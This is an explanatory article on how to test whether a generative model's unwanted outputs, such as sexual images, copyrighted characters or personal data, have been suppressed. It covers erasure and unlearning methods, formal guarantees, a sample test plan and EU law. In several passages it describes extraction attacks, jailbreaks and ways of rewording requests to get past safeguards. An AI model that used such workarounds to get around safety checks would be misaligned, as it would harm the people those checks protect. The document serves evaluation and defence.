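# How to Test Whether a Generative Model's Unwanted Outputs Have Been Suppressed

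## What it means to suppress an output, and where the methods act

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce new text, pictures or other material in response to a prompt, usually a short written instruction. Developers train them on very large collections of examples, many taken from the web. These collections contain pornography, personal details and copyrighted works, and the trained models can produce the same kinds of material. *VisualErase* (2026), a paper on one countermeasure for image models, notes that such models reproduce things such as artistic styles, recognisable people and explicit content, and that it remains difficult to filter web-scale training collections exhaustively.

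Countermeasures aim for either suppression or removal. Suppression makes a model or product less likely to output the targeted material, regardless of what remains in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds). Removal eliminates the targeted data's influence on the model, or the model's ability to produce the targeted material. A tester can see the same output in either case because of how models produce outputs and where developers can intervene.

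### How the models produce outputs

Most research on suppression in image generators concerns diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2. In training, a program adds small amounts of random noise to real pictures over many steps until only noise is left (the textbook *Generative Models*, 2026). The model has to learn the reverse process, from noise back to data (Lai, Song and colleagues, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). In practice, a neural network learns to estimate the noise in a noisy picture. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, subtracts part of that estimate, and repeats the last two steps some tens of times. The starting noise is random, so the same prompt gives a different picture on each run.

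The prompt enters at every step. A separate component turns the words into lists of numbers, and layers of the network known as cross-attention layers relate each region of the unfinished picture to those numbers. The program then computes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the rule as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

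guided estimate = ε(z, ∅) + ω · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

Here z is the unfinished picture, c the prompt, ∅ the empty prompt, ε the network's noise estimate, and ω a number that sets how strongly the prompt influences the picture. The bracketed term is the prompt's entire contribution. If it shrinks to zero, the model still draws a picture of something from the first term.

A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; the program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, treats a model as a probability P(y | x) for each output y given an input x. A method that suppresses a sentence lowers its probability, but seldom to zero. Some image generators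 work similarly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts the diffusion model DALL·E with GPT-4o's built-in image generation, which is autoregressive, meaning that the model produces a picture piece by piece.

Most of what a useful model learns is general, such as how phone numbers look or what cartoon mice have in common. Models also memorise part of their training data and can reproduce it exactly or nearly so. How generalisation and memorisation relate is still an open research question, according to the position paper *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025). The difference matters for suppression. Suppose a language model completes "Her phone number is" with a real woman's number. It may have memorised a web page that gave the number, or it may have generated plausible digits that happen to match hers. Deleting the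 web page from the training data addresses only the first possibility.

### Where a measure can act

Developers can start by filtering the training data. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered LAION-5B, a web collection of captioned pictures, with a classifier for unsafe images before training. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes filtering that reduces the personal information in the training set. The makers of CommonCanvas, an image model discussed below, addressed copyright by training only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. Filtering has to happen before training because removing data later means retraining the model from scratch, which *AEGIS* (2026) describes as slow and resource-intensive.

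The next place to intervene is the weights of a finished model. In image models this is usually called concept erasure, which means changing the model so that it no longer generates a chosen object, person, style or kind of content. *SHIFT* (2026) describes several versions. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. To erase nudity, it uses the teacher to compute a noise estimate pushed away from nudity, then trains a second copy to produce that estimate by itself when the prompt asks for nudity. Concept Ablation redirects the target to a neutral substitute, so a character's name might produce an ordinary cartoon animal. Unified Concept Editing changes the cross-attention layers in a single calculation, without further training, though according to *SHIFT* it may not fully remove concrete objects.

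For language models the common term is unlearning: changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen data or knowledge. A developer who wants a model to lose a person's records collects them in a forget set, the examples that tell the method what to target. Ordinary training raises the probability of each example's text, and gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set. Reversed training easily damages everything else, so developers often add a retain set of examples whose handling should stay as it was, and minimise

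total loss = forget loss + λ · retain loss,

where λ sets the weight of the second aim. Refusal training takes another route and teaches the model to answer questions about the records with a phrase such as "I don't know". Researchers have tried unlearning on copyrighted books too. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, cite models that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels and could still infer a good deal about the stories from open sources such as Wikipedia articles.

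A developer can also leave the weights alone and steer each generation as it happens. Safe latent diffusion, a method for suppressing unsafe images, subtracts a term from the guided estimate: γ · [ε(z, h) − ε(z, ∅)], where h describes the unsafe content and γ takes effect only when the emerging picture is heading towards it. Kil and colleagues object that when one description covers something as broad as "sexual content", strong steering distorts harmless parts of the picture and weak steering misses unsafe content. Their own method adds example pictures to help find the regions that need changing. For copyrighted work, a developer can use a negative prompt, which describes what the picture should avoid. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) substitutes this description for the empty prompt in the guidance rule. At the paper's default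 setting of ω = 7.5, the result is 7.5 times the estimate for the wanted content minus 6.5 times the estimate for the unwanted content. In language models, some methods look up protected material in a separate store while the model is answering and block the tokens that match it, which would suit a private address or phone number.

Filters act outside the model. An input filter blocks a prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the result before the user sees it. Stable Diffusion, for example, has a separate classifier for unsafe images, documented in CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*. A filter for private data could compare each output with a list of protected names and numbers, but someone would have to keep that list. Similarly, a copyright filter that blocks Spiderman must be able to recognise him. Cooper and colleagues conclude that even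 if a developer could remove every trace of the character from the model, it might be infeasible to remove him from the surrounding system.

Commercial products combine these layers. OpenAI describes the chat model in ChatGPT as the first line of defence, because its training lets it refuse to call the image generator. This is refusal training in the chat model, and it acts as an input filter for the image generator. Results for Images 2.5 give an idea of how much such layers contribute. OpenAI tested the larger product with prompts written to produce sexual images that break its rules, and 89.1% of them ended in a block, 10.4% in a safe picture and 0.52% in a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. The 0.52% is a rate for the product and is little evidence of what the image model would draw with the safeguards off. OpenAI also does not separate the requests it stopped before drawing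 from the pictures it caught afterwards.

### Removing information and suppressing outputs

A change to the weights may suppress a concept without removing it, as a filter does. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) comes close to equating weight changes with removal when it contrasts filters, which leave the model's internal knowledge unchanged, with concept erasure, which modifies that knowledge directly. *AEGIS* goes further and states that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can remove a concept fundamentally.

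Cooper and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression differently. They define removal as taking away the effect of particular training data, which is normally done by deleting the data and training a new model. The field calls this the "gold standard" of unlearning. It produces a never-taught model, which is trained in the same way but without the targeted data. Some methods give the same guarantee with less retraining, but they need a special training procedure from the start, so a developer cannot apply them to an existing model. Cooper and colleagues count most other methods used on generative models as suppression, including most changes to the weights, because these methods make an output less likely without guaranteeing anything about what the model still contains.

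Ren and colleagues instead classify methods by what their designers intend. They count gradient ascent as removal, because it is meant to erase knowledge, and refusal training as suppression. But they also review findings that many methods meant for removal may in practice behave like suppression. Testing is therefore needed to determine what a method has achieved, whatever its designers intended and wherever it acts.

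Cooper and colleagues use this distinction to derive five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods deliver. Suppressing outputs does not replace removing training data, so if a law requires deletion, a filter probably does not satisfy it, however well it works. Removing data also does not guarantee that the outputs stop, because the model generalises from what is left. If a developer deletes too little, the model can still produce the output, but deleting everything connected with Spiderman, for example, would also remove data about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue.

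The third mismatch is between a model and its outputs. Suppose a developer retrains a medical chatbot without one patient's records. A user who types in that patient's age and address may still get a correct guess about her health, based on the prompt and the records of similar people. The fourth is between outputs and their uses, since a person can use an innocuous answer to cause harm, and no change to the model controls that. Finally, unlearning one set of facts can unintentionally change the answers to questions that seem unrelated.

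### The CommonCanvas case

CommonCanvas, a family of diffusion models, illustrates the second mismatch. The models were trained on about 70 million Creative Commons-licensed pictures with captions written by software. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), Cooper's thesis, reports that the largest model did about as well as Stable Diffusion 2 when people compared their pictures, although its training set was less than 3% of the size of the LAION collection. The training set contains no unlicensed, in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse, who appears only in people's own licensed photographs, such as those from visits to Disney World. For a copyright holder who wants the unlicensed pictures gone, this is close to the ideal result of retraining. Yet when prompted with "Mickey Mouse", the model produces images that Cooper and colleagues think could count as substantially similar to the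 character, which is the standard US copyright law applies to copies.

Alkhatib and colleagues repeated the exercise with a larger CommonCanvas model and obtained recognisable pictures of SpongeBob using only his name as the prompt. They argue from such cases that unlearning should aim for guarantees about outputs rather than resemblance to a retrained model.

A few pictures are enough to refute the claim that clean training data guarantees clean outputs, but they don't measure how often the characters appear. They also don't show that a model can draw what it has never encountered, since the photographs did show Mickey Mouse, and a licence does not rule out snapshots of SpongeBob toys or costumes. The captioning software may also have contributed by correctly naming a character in a photograph when the photograph's owner had not. The developers removed a set of files, but other files still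 contained enough about the character for the model to draw him.

A harmless output alone can't show whether a model has lost a concept or the method has only diverted the word for it. After a developer erases "dog" from an image model, the prompt "image of a dog" often yields a coherent picture with no dog in it, and researchers often count this as success. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) explains why this reading is appealing. A model given a nonsense string such as "asdf hjasfk" also tends to return a coherent picture, so the dogless picture looks like the response of a model to which the word means nothing. But the guidance rule produces a picture whenever the prompt steers the model only weakly or toward something else, and this can happen while the ability to draw dogs remains in the weights. If it does remain, a different wording,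 or a photograph of a dog with part of it blanked out for the model to fill in, may bring the dog back.

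## Stating what the test must show

A developer who reports having suppressed some material may be making any of four claims. The ordinary-user claim is that people who use the product normally rarely receive the material. The determined-user claim is that someone trying to get it with prompts alone can't do so within a stated budget. The weight-holder claim is that someone with a copy of the weights can't restore the material more easily than they could get it elsewhere. The never-taught claim is that the model behaves like one trained in the same way without the targeted data. The same result can support one of these claims and refute another, so a tester has to decide which claim to test before choosing prompts.

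### What each claim requires

Each claim assumes that a tester or attacker has a certain access level: prompts only, a language model's output probabilities, or the weights. Each claim also needs a comparison, because a hit rate (the share of outputs that contain the targeted material under stated prompts and settings) is hard to interpret on its own.

| Claim | Access level | Comparison | Evidence needed | Refuting result |
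|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Prompts only, filters on | The product before the change | Hit rate on prompts typical of real use | A hit rate reliably above the agreed limit |
| Determined user | Prompts only, with a budget of attempts, time and skill | The product before the change, attacked with the same budget | A serious search that succeeds on the old product and fails on the new one | One confirmed success within the budget |
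| Weight holder | Weights | A similar model that never had the material | The cost of restoring the material, set against the cost of the cheapest other source | A restoration that costs less than that source |
| Never taught | Usually the weights and the training data | Models retrained without the targeted data | Matching behaviour across many tests and training runs | A consistent difference in either direction |

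Comparing the changed model with the original guards against crediting the change for a pass it did not cause. Suppose a tester generates 1,000 pictures after a change and finds the character in none of them. If the original model also produced none from the same prompts, the result is not evidence that the change worked.

The ordinary-user claim can hold while the determined-user claim fails, or the reverse, because the first concerns how often the character appears and the second concerns whether a person can get it at least once. If each picture has an independent chance r of showing the character, the chance that at least one of n pictures shows it is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. At r = 0.1%, which may be low enough for ordinary use, a person who requests 1,000 pictures has a 63% chance of getting the character. Conversely, if r is one in a million, a service that draws 100 million pictures a day produces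 about 100 pictures of the character daily, while a person limited to 10,000 attempts has only a 1% chance of getting one. A determined user's chance is probably higher than the formula gives, since they learn from failed prompts and r goes up.

A budget has to specify the user's skill as well as the number of attempts. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe experiments that extracted long, nearly exact passages of books from commercial language models. The experimenters sometimes needed jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. Under a budget that excluded jailbreaks, some of these models could have passed even though a slightly more skilled user would have extracted the text.

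The user's level of access can matter even more. Lemley and Cooper point out that a passage with a 0.1% chance of appearing may still be the most likely single continuation of a prompt. A user who receives randomly drawn text would need about 1,000 attempts on average to get it. Someone who controls how the program chooses tokens can make it search for the most probable text instead and will often get the passage on the first try.

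For the weight-holder claim, the tester has to specify what material the claim covers. If it is a particular set of published pictures, the alternative source may be a web search that takes seconds. If it is the ability to draw a character in new scenes, the alternative may be to collect pictures of the character and train another model on them. An unpublished home address may have no alternative source, in which case almost any successful restoration refutes the claim.

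The never-taught claim depends on which data is left out. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives the example of leaving out copyrighted pictures of Spiderman but keeping photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Leaving out the photographs too would give a different never-taught model, probably with a different hit rate. As CommonCanvas showed, a model can meet the never-taught claim without meeting the ordinary-user claim.

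### Closeness to a retrained model

The never-taught claim has a standard formal version. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so retraining twice gives two different models. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines unlearning as exact when the unlearning procedure and retraining produce the same probability distribution over models, which agreement on a finite list of prompts isn't enough to establish.

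Approximate unlearning allows a margin. The usual form borrows its inequality from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how far one training example can affect the result of a computation. Let U be the model that unlearning produces and R the model that retraining produces. For every set S of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ, and Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning. The inequalities also hold for anything computed from the model, including its pictures, so a tester can replace "the model is in S" with "the picture shows the character".

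Suppose retrained models draw the character in 2% of pictures for some prompt, and a developer claims ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001. Unlearned models must then draw it in between 1.2% and 3.4% of pictures. A method that brings the rate down to zero would fail the never-taught claim, even though it would please the character's owner.

The formal claim is hard to test directly because its probabilities are taken over many training runs. Comparing one retrained model with one unlearned model therefore can't establish ε. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* adds that nearly all methods with proofs of this kind were developed for models that classify or predict, and don't transfer readily to generative ones. Ren and colleagues use a looser definition, in which unlearning should bring the model's output distribution as close as possible to the retrained model's by some measure of distance. This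 is easier to work with, but the tester still has to decide how close is close enough.

### Near access-freeness

A copyright holder may care only about what comes out. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a definition for this case, called near access-freeness. It compares a model p with a "safe" model that had no access to a given work, and limits how much more likely p is to produce any particular output. With their strictest measure, the maximum divergence, a model is k-near access-free if for every prompt x, every protected work and every output y,

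log₂ [p(y|x) / safe(y|x)] ≤ k.

Adding up over all the outputs that belong to some event E gives

p(E|x) ≤ 2^k · safe(E|x).

E might be "the output is substantially similar to the work". k is measured in bits, so each additional bit doubles the allowance.

Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. The developer splits the training data so that each protected work falls in only one half, then trains a model on each half. For any protected work, one of the two models was trained without it and serves as the safe model. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

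For example, suppose picture A is in the first half, picture B is in the second, and the two models agree on everything else.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller value | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of A | 0.400 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0017 |
| Copy of B | 0.001 | 0.400 | 0.001 | 0.0017 |
| Anything else | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.9967 |

The smaller values add up to 0.601, so rescaling multiplies each by 1/0.601, or 1.66. That makes k = log₂ 1.66, about 0.73 bits. The safe model for A is Model 2, which produces A by accident with probability 0.001, so the upper bound on the combined model's probability of producing A is 1.66 × 0.001, about 0.0017. Its actual probability equals this bound. The original models each copied a picture 40% of the time, and the combined model copies each picture about 0.17% of the time.

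The accidental rate of 0.001 keeps the arithmetic simple, but Vyas and colleagues expect the real rate to shrink exponentially with the length of the work. As a rough equivalent for text, Lemley and Cooper describe measurements of how likely a model was to produce passages from books it could not have memorised, such as sequels published after its training. The probabilities lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. A memorised passage that appears once in 1,000 attempts is at least 10¹³ times as likely, a gap of about 43 bits.

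### Objections, and the clean-room alternative

The guarantee weakens as k grows, and in the construction above k depends on the prompt. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that k can be large enough to allow copying. He imagines a training program that also stores each work in a lookup table under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. When a user enters the description of A, Model 1 returns A with certainty. Model 2 has never seen A and gives it a probability of, say, one in a million. The smaller of the two probabilities is then one in a million for A and zero for everything else, so rescaling raises the probability of A to one. The combined model copies A every time. The theorem still holds, but k for that prompt is about 20 bits, so the bound on the probability of A is 2²⁰ × 10⁻⁶, or roughly 1, which allows the copying.

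Requiring one small k for all prompts doesn't solve the problem, because the bound covers one output at a time. In another of Cohen's constructions, the safe model tosses a fair coin and the real model tosses one slightly biased by the training data. With k = 0.1, the biased coin matches a chosen bit of the data 53.6% of the time. A little over 1,000 tosses are enough to recover that bit with 99% confidence. A user who keeps prompting the model can rebuild the whole dataset.

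Nobody would train a model in either of these ways, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings. But there is experimental evidence against it too. *VA3* (Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, 2023) attacked a related method, which draws outputs from an ordinary model and rejects any that are too much more probable under that model than under a safe one. The attacker requests many pictures and keeps the one closest to the target. According to Cohen's summary, this raised the success rate from 0.40% to 13.64% when the prompt was the picture's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% when the prompts were optimised for the attack. Cohen gives more weight to the success rates for single pictures than to the higher rates from repeated requests, because the prompts were a few words long and contained nothing protected. He also notes that the experiment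 accepted a fixed share of outputs instead of fixing k, so the published guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

One practical objection is that the safe model must be trained without the work, including copies and close derivatives, and finding all of these in a web-scale collection is probably infeasible. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran use this point to argue more broadly that copyright can't be reduced to a privacy-style formula. They find such formulas too lenient when a protected work also appears inside other works, and too strict in restricting ideas and lawful uses. Cohen replies that nobody proposes to replace copyright law with a formula. He argues that a sufficient condition can be useful even if it is too strict, but not if it is too lenient.

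Cohen's alternative, clean-room copyright protection, covers everything a user does with a model, not just one prompt. A user is β-blameless if, using a model trained without a given work or anything derived from it, they would have at most a β chance of producing something substantially similar to a work missing from that model's training data. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of copying any protected work with the real model.

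Cohen proves that differentially private training achieves this when no copyrighted work is the source of more than one training item. If the data draw on N copyrighted works, the guarantee holds for any κ of at least (e^ε · N + 1)β + Nδ. This guarantee is weak for large models. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, the multiplier on β is about 30 million, so a user with a one-in-a-billion chance of accidental copying is guaranteed only that the chance of copying is at most 3%. Cohen considers the result mostly theoretical at that size and more practical for datasets of tens of thousands of items.

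The definition also has a weakness for testers, because nobody, not even the user, can check whether the user is blameless. Cohen believes that careful people can avoid copying works they know, but admits that he has no good argument for this. His approach still improves on a single-prompt test because it compares the same person doing the same task with and without a given work in the training data.

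### Does it matter what stays in the weights?

The formal definitions give different results for a model that stores its entire training set and never reveals any of it. The never-taught claim is false for such a model. Vyas and colleagues observe that the model would also completely violate differential privacy, but might well not infringe copyright.

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, defend judging models by their outputs. They compare the weights to an encrypted file whose key nobody holds. Such a file contains all the information in a work but arguably isn't a copy of it. They also object that extraction (getting a model to output memorised training data) relies on what the attacker supplies. For instance, researchers recovered passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting with other passages from the book. A successful attack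 shows that the weights contain information about the book, but in their view it doesn't show that the model holds a copy.

Lemley and Cooper give more weight to how little the attacker sometimes has to supply. A word processor can produce *Hamlet* only if someone types in the whole play, but Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model, can produce all or much of the first Harry Potter book from a short opening extract. Given any 50 tokens of the book, it reproduces the next 50 exactly with a probability above 95%. Thousands of attempts to extract other books, such as *Sandman Slim*, produced nothing substantial, and Lemley and Cooper conclude that the models apparently hold no copy of those books in a meaningful legal sense. They say "apparently" because extraction methods keep improving.

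The two sides disagree less than it first appears, since both care about how easily the material can be retrieved, which depends heavily on who holds the weights. The operator of a hosted service keeps the filters in place, sees the prompts and can fix a weakness when someone finds one. Lemley and Cooper suggest that users probably won't make 1,000 attempts to extract a work they can get elsewhere, and that guardrails may make extraction harder still. If the concern is what users receive, the ordinary-user and determined-user claims address most of it, and knowledge left in the weights is mainly a risk if the weights are stolen or a filter fails.

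Anyone who downloads openly released weights can delete the filter, control how the model chooses tokens and train it further. The developer can't recall the copies when a better attack appears, so leftover knowledge matters even if no user of the developer's own website sees it, and the developer needs evidence for the weight-holder claim. Some hosted services fall in between because they let customers fine-tune a model. Lemley and Cooper cite work in which fine-tuning on some books made it possible to extract other copyrighted books from the original training data. A test that uses only prompts would miss this kind of extraction.

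Where the law requires deletion, the never-taught claim is the relevant one, and the law determines how closely the developer has to meet it.

### A running example

A hypothetical company runs a hosted service that turns text prompts into pictures. A studio sends it 40 pictures of a cartoon character and asks it to stop drawing the character. The studio doesn't supply the character's name, a description, or a list of the films or books it appears in. The company changes the model's weights and adds an output filter. Users can enter text, but they can't upload pictures, fine-tune the model or download it.

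The company commits to the ordinary-user and determined-user claims for the complete product, with all filters on and prompts-only access. It doesn't need the weight-holder claim, since nobody outside the company has the weights. The never-taught claim would be a poor target because the company can't tell which of its training pictures show the character, and a retrained model might still learn to draw it from fan art.

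The company states that in ordinary use, when people ask for cartoon characters of this general kind without trying to get around the safeguards, at most 1 picture in 1,000 will show the character. The filter passes only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate is at most 0.1%. The company also requires that the original model, without the filter, draw the character in at least 5% of pictures made from the test prompts, because prompts that produce it less often are too weak to test the filter.

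In the test for determined users, five testers each get one working week and 2,000 pictures. They have seen the 40 pictures and know there is a filter. The product fails if it produces a single confirmed picture of the character. This standard is much stricter than the one for ordinary use, because a product that produced the character in exactly 0.1% of pictures would give each tester an 86% chance of getting at least one picture of it. The product could pass one test and fail the other, so the company will report the two results separately.

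Xu and colleagues recommend setting limits on lost abilities in advance too, because a service that draws nothing would pass both tests. The company decides that the share of acceptable pictures of other cartoon characters may fall by at most two percentage points. It also adopts their rule that a claim is unsupported if a test is missing, however good the other results are.

The company writes all of this down, along with the prompts and the procedure for deciding what counts as a hit, before generating any pictures. Otherwise, someone could change the standard after seeing the results. If the character turned up in 6 of 3,000 pictures, twice the permitted rate, someone might argue that the prompts behind most of them weren't ordinary after all. Fixing the list of prompts beforehand rules out that argument, so the product fails the test.

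## What the law requires, and what it lets testers do

The company in the running example chose its own limits, but EU law now sets one for sexual images of real people and of children, though without giving a number. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate material of people who haven't consented to it. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ban to the Act. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that national authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. People can also complain to these authorities or go directly to court.

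### What the ban covers

The ban is in Article 5 of the amended Act, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. When the person depicted is an adult, it covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activity. Consent lifts the ban only if the person gave it freely and explicitly for that particular use. The ban does not cover edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity, such as brightening an existing nude photograph.

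The regulation's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, add some detail. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent website's edition of them, explains that they don't bind on their own, but that authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. Under recital 12, a picture is realistic if the person's face or body looks credible, even in an absurd setting, but cartoonish bodies don't count.

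A tester can't measure all this with a nudity detector. The detector may recognise exposed skin, but it can't determine whether the person exists, whether anyone could identify them or whether they agreed to the picture. Counting every nude picture as banned material would overstate the rate, sometimes by a lot.

For children, Article 5 relies on the definitions in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. The allowance for an adult's consent does not extend to children. Recital 11 includes wholly synthetic material, so the ban can apply even if no real child appears in the picture.

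A provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market, breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make such material, as with "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs. The ban can also apply to a system built for something else, such as an ordinary picture editor, but only if making the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that takes no significant technical modification, and the system also lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Businesses that only use a system break the ban if they use it for the purpose of making the material, but an accidental output doesn't put them in breach.

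### The test that recital 12 implies

According to recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. The assessment must cover foreseeable ways of getting around them "without significant technical modification". A provider would struggle to demonstrate a reduction without a test, though the regulation doesn't prescribe one.

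A tester could start with the safeguards off. If the system rarely makes the material even then, the provider can argue that the material isn't a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. If the system often makes it, the tester repeats the same requests with the safeguards on, and the drop in the hit rate estimates how much the safeguards contribute. Next, people try to get around the safeguards, for example by rewording requests or spreading one request over several edits. This is a version of the determined-user claim in which the law, rather than the company, sets the user's level of skill. Finally, the tester reports the workarounds that succeeded and checks whether the provider fixes them, because Article 5 requires providers to correct misuse as well as prevent it.

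None of this requires developers to remove a model's ability to draw the material. Recital 12's examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, output filters and procedures for acting on complaints. A hosted service could therefore comply even if its model could still draw the material, as long as users couldn't get it to do so.

Models with open weights are harder to assess. Deleting a separate safety filter often means changing only a few lines of code. Loading a ready-made file that changes the weights is a deeper modification but may take less skill. The regulation doesn't define "significant", so it's unclear which of these a provider must defend against. Under Recital 12, the corrections that are reasonable after someone has bypassed a safeguard depend partly on how the model was released, including whether it was released as open source.

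The missing number also matters for hosted services. At the 0.52% success rate in OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, a million requests for forbidden sexual pictures would produce about 5,200, though not necessarily of the kind the EU bans. A regulator could reasonably consider that rate low and still call 5,200 pictures a serious failure. A tester should report the rate before and after the safeguards, and the expected number of pictures at the product's actual volume.

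Article 5 is also stricter than recital 12. It calls for safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts a sufficient reduction. A provider that defends itself by pointing to a reduction is relying on the recital, which isn't binding. Because adequacy depends on the state of the art, a product with an unchanged hit rate could pass one year and fail the next if competitors' safeguards improve.

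The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The guidelines will add to its existing ones on prohibited AI practices, according to the Romanian news article *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*. Even once finalised, they won't settle what the bans mean, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

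### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the ban emphasise prevention. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the law, argues in TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that victims previously had to seek a remedy after finding an image, and that the ban stops such images at the source. Sergey Lagodinsky, another member of the Parliament, similarly says in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he wanted to ban the underlying technology instead of reprimanding platforms. The article names the chatbot Grok as a major source of such images. The law professor Philipp Hacker is more cautious. He expects the ban to make such images harder to create and to push large companies, at least, to think more about safeguards.

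Large companies may not be the main problem. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the ban, but a provider's good test results are no evidence about sites that ignore the law. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also put pressure on services that people use to find these tools, asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps.

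Supporters' main reservation about the ban concerns safeguards that fail despite a provider's efforts. Before the law was final, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, that no provider can guarantee its safeguards will withstand every workaround. They wanted providers to be liable only for systems without adequate safeguards, and they opposed a blanket ban on systems whose safeguards take considerable effort to bypass. If a third party strips out the safeguards and builds a new system, they would hold that party responsible instead of the original provider. The final law matches their position on adequate safeguards. They also wanted providers to review and test safeguards regularly, but Article 5 sets no schedule for this.

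### Copyright and data protection

Testers have even less to measure against in copyright law. US courts have no fixed formula for deciding whether two works are substantially similar. Anyone may draw a cheerful cartoon mouse, but at some level of detail the drawing copies someone's particular mouse. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930, in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, that nobody had ever been able to fix that boundary and nobody ever could. US courts still differ in how they compare works. Software can rank pictures by similarity so that people examine the closest ones first, but no score marks the legal limit.

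Two rulings from November 2025 concern whether a model can be a copy. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German society that represents songwriters and music publishers sued over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, because the matches were too long and specific to be a coincidence. It held that the memorised lyrics in the weights were copies and that the exception for text and data mining didn't cover them. It also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the lyrics in the outputs. The judgment was open to appeal.

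A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had rejected the argument that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. The judge reasoned that a model isn't a copy of works it doesn't store or reproduce, even if training on them shaped its weights. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. Getty had dropped its copyright claim about outputs during the trial, after Stability blocked the prompts at issue.

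The evidence explains part of the difference. The Munich court saw near-exact lyrics, while the surviving copyright claim in London didn't depend on extracting any photograph. But suppression still has a different legal effect under each ruling. In London, blocking prompts was enough to end the part of the dispute about outputs. A filter that blocks song lyrics also stops the infringing outputs, but under the Munich court's reasoning it would leave an unlawful copy in the weights, and extracting the lyrics with the filter off would be evidence of that copy.

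Data protection law can also apply to the model itself, not only to its outputs. The EU's rules don't apply to anonymous information, so a developer may want to show that a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set out the conditions in Opinion 28/2024. There must be an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. Regulators decide case by case and must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

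This requires more than typing in names and checking for addresses. The opinion treats resistance to known attacks as relevant evidence, including attempts to reconstruct training data or to work out whether a particular record was in the training set (membership inference). It also distinguishes between a model that only a few employees can reach and one that anybody can download, so an output filter is little evidence of anonymity if outsiders can obtain the weights.

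### When the test itself is a crime

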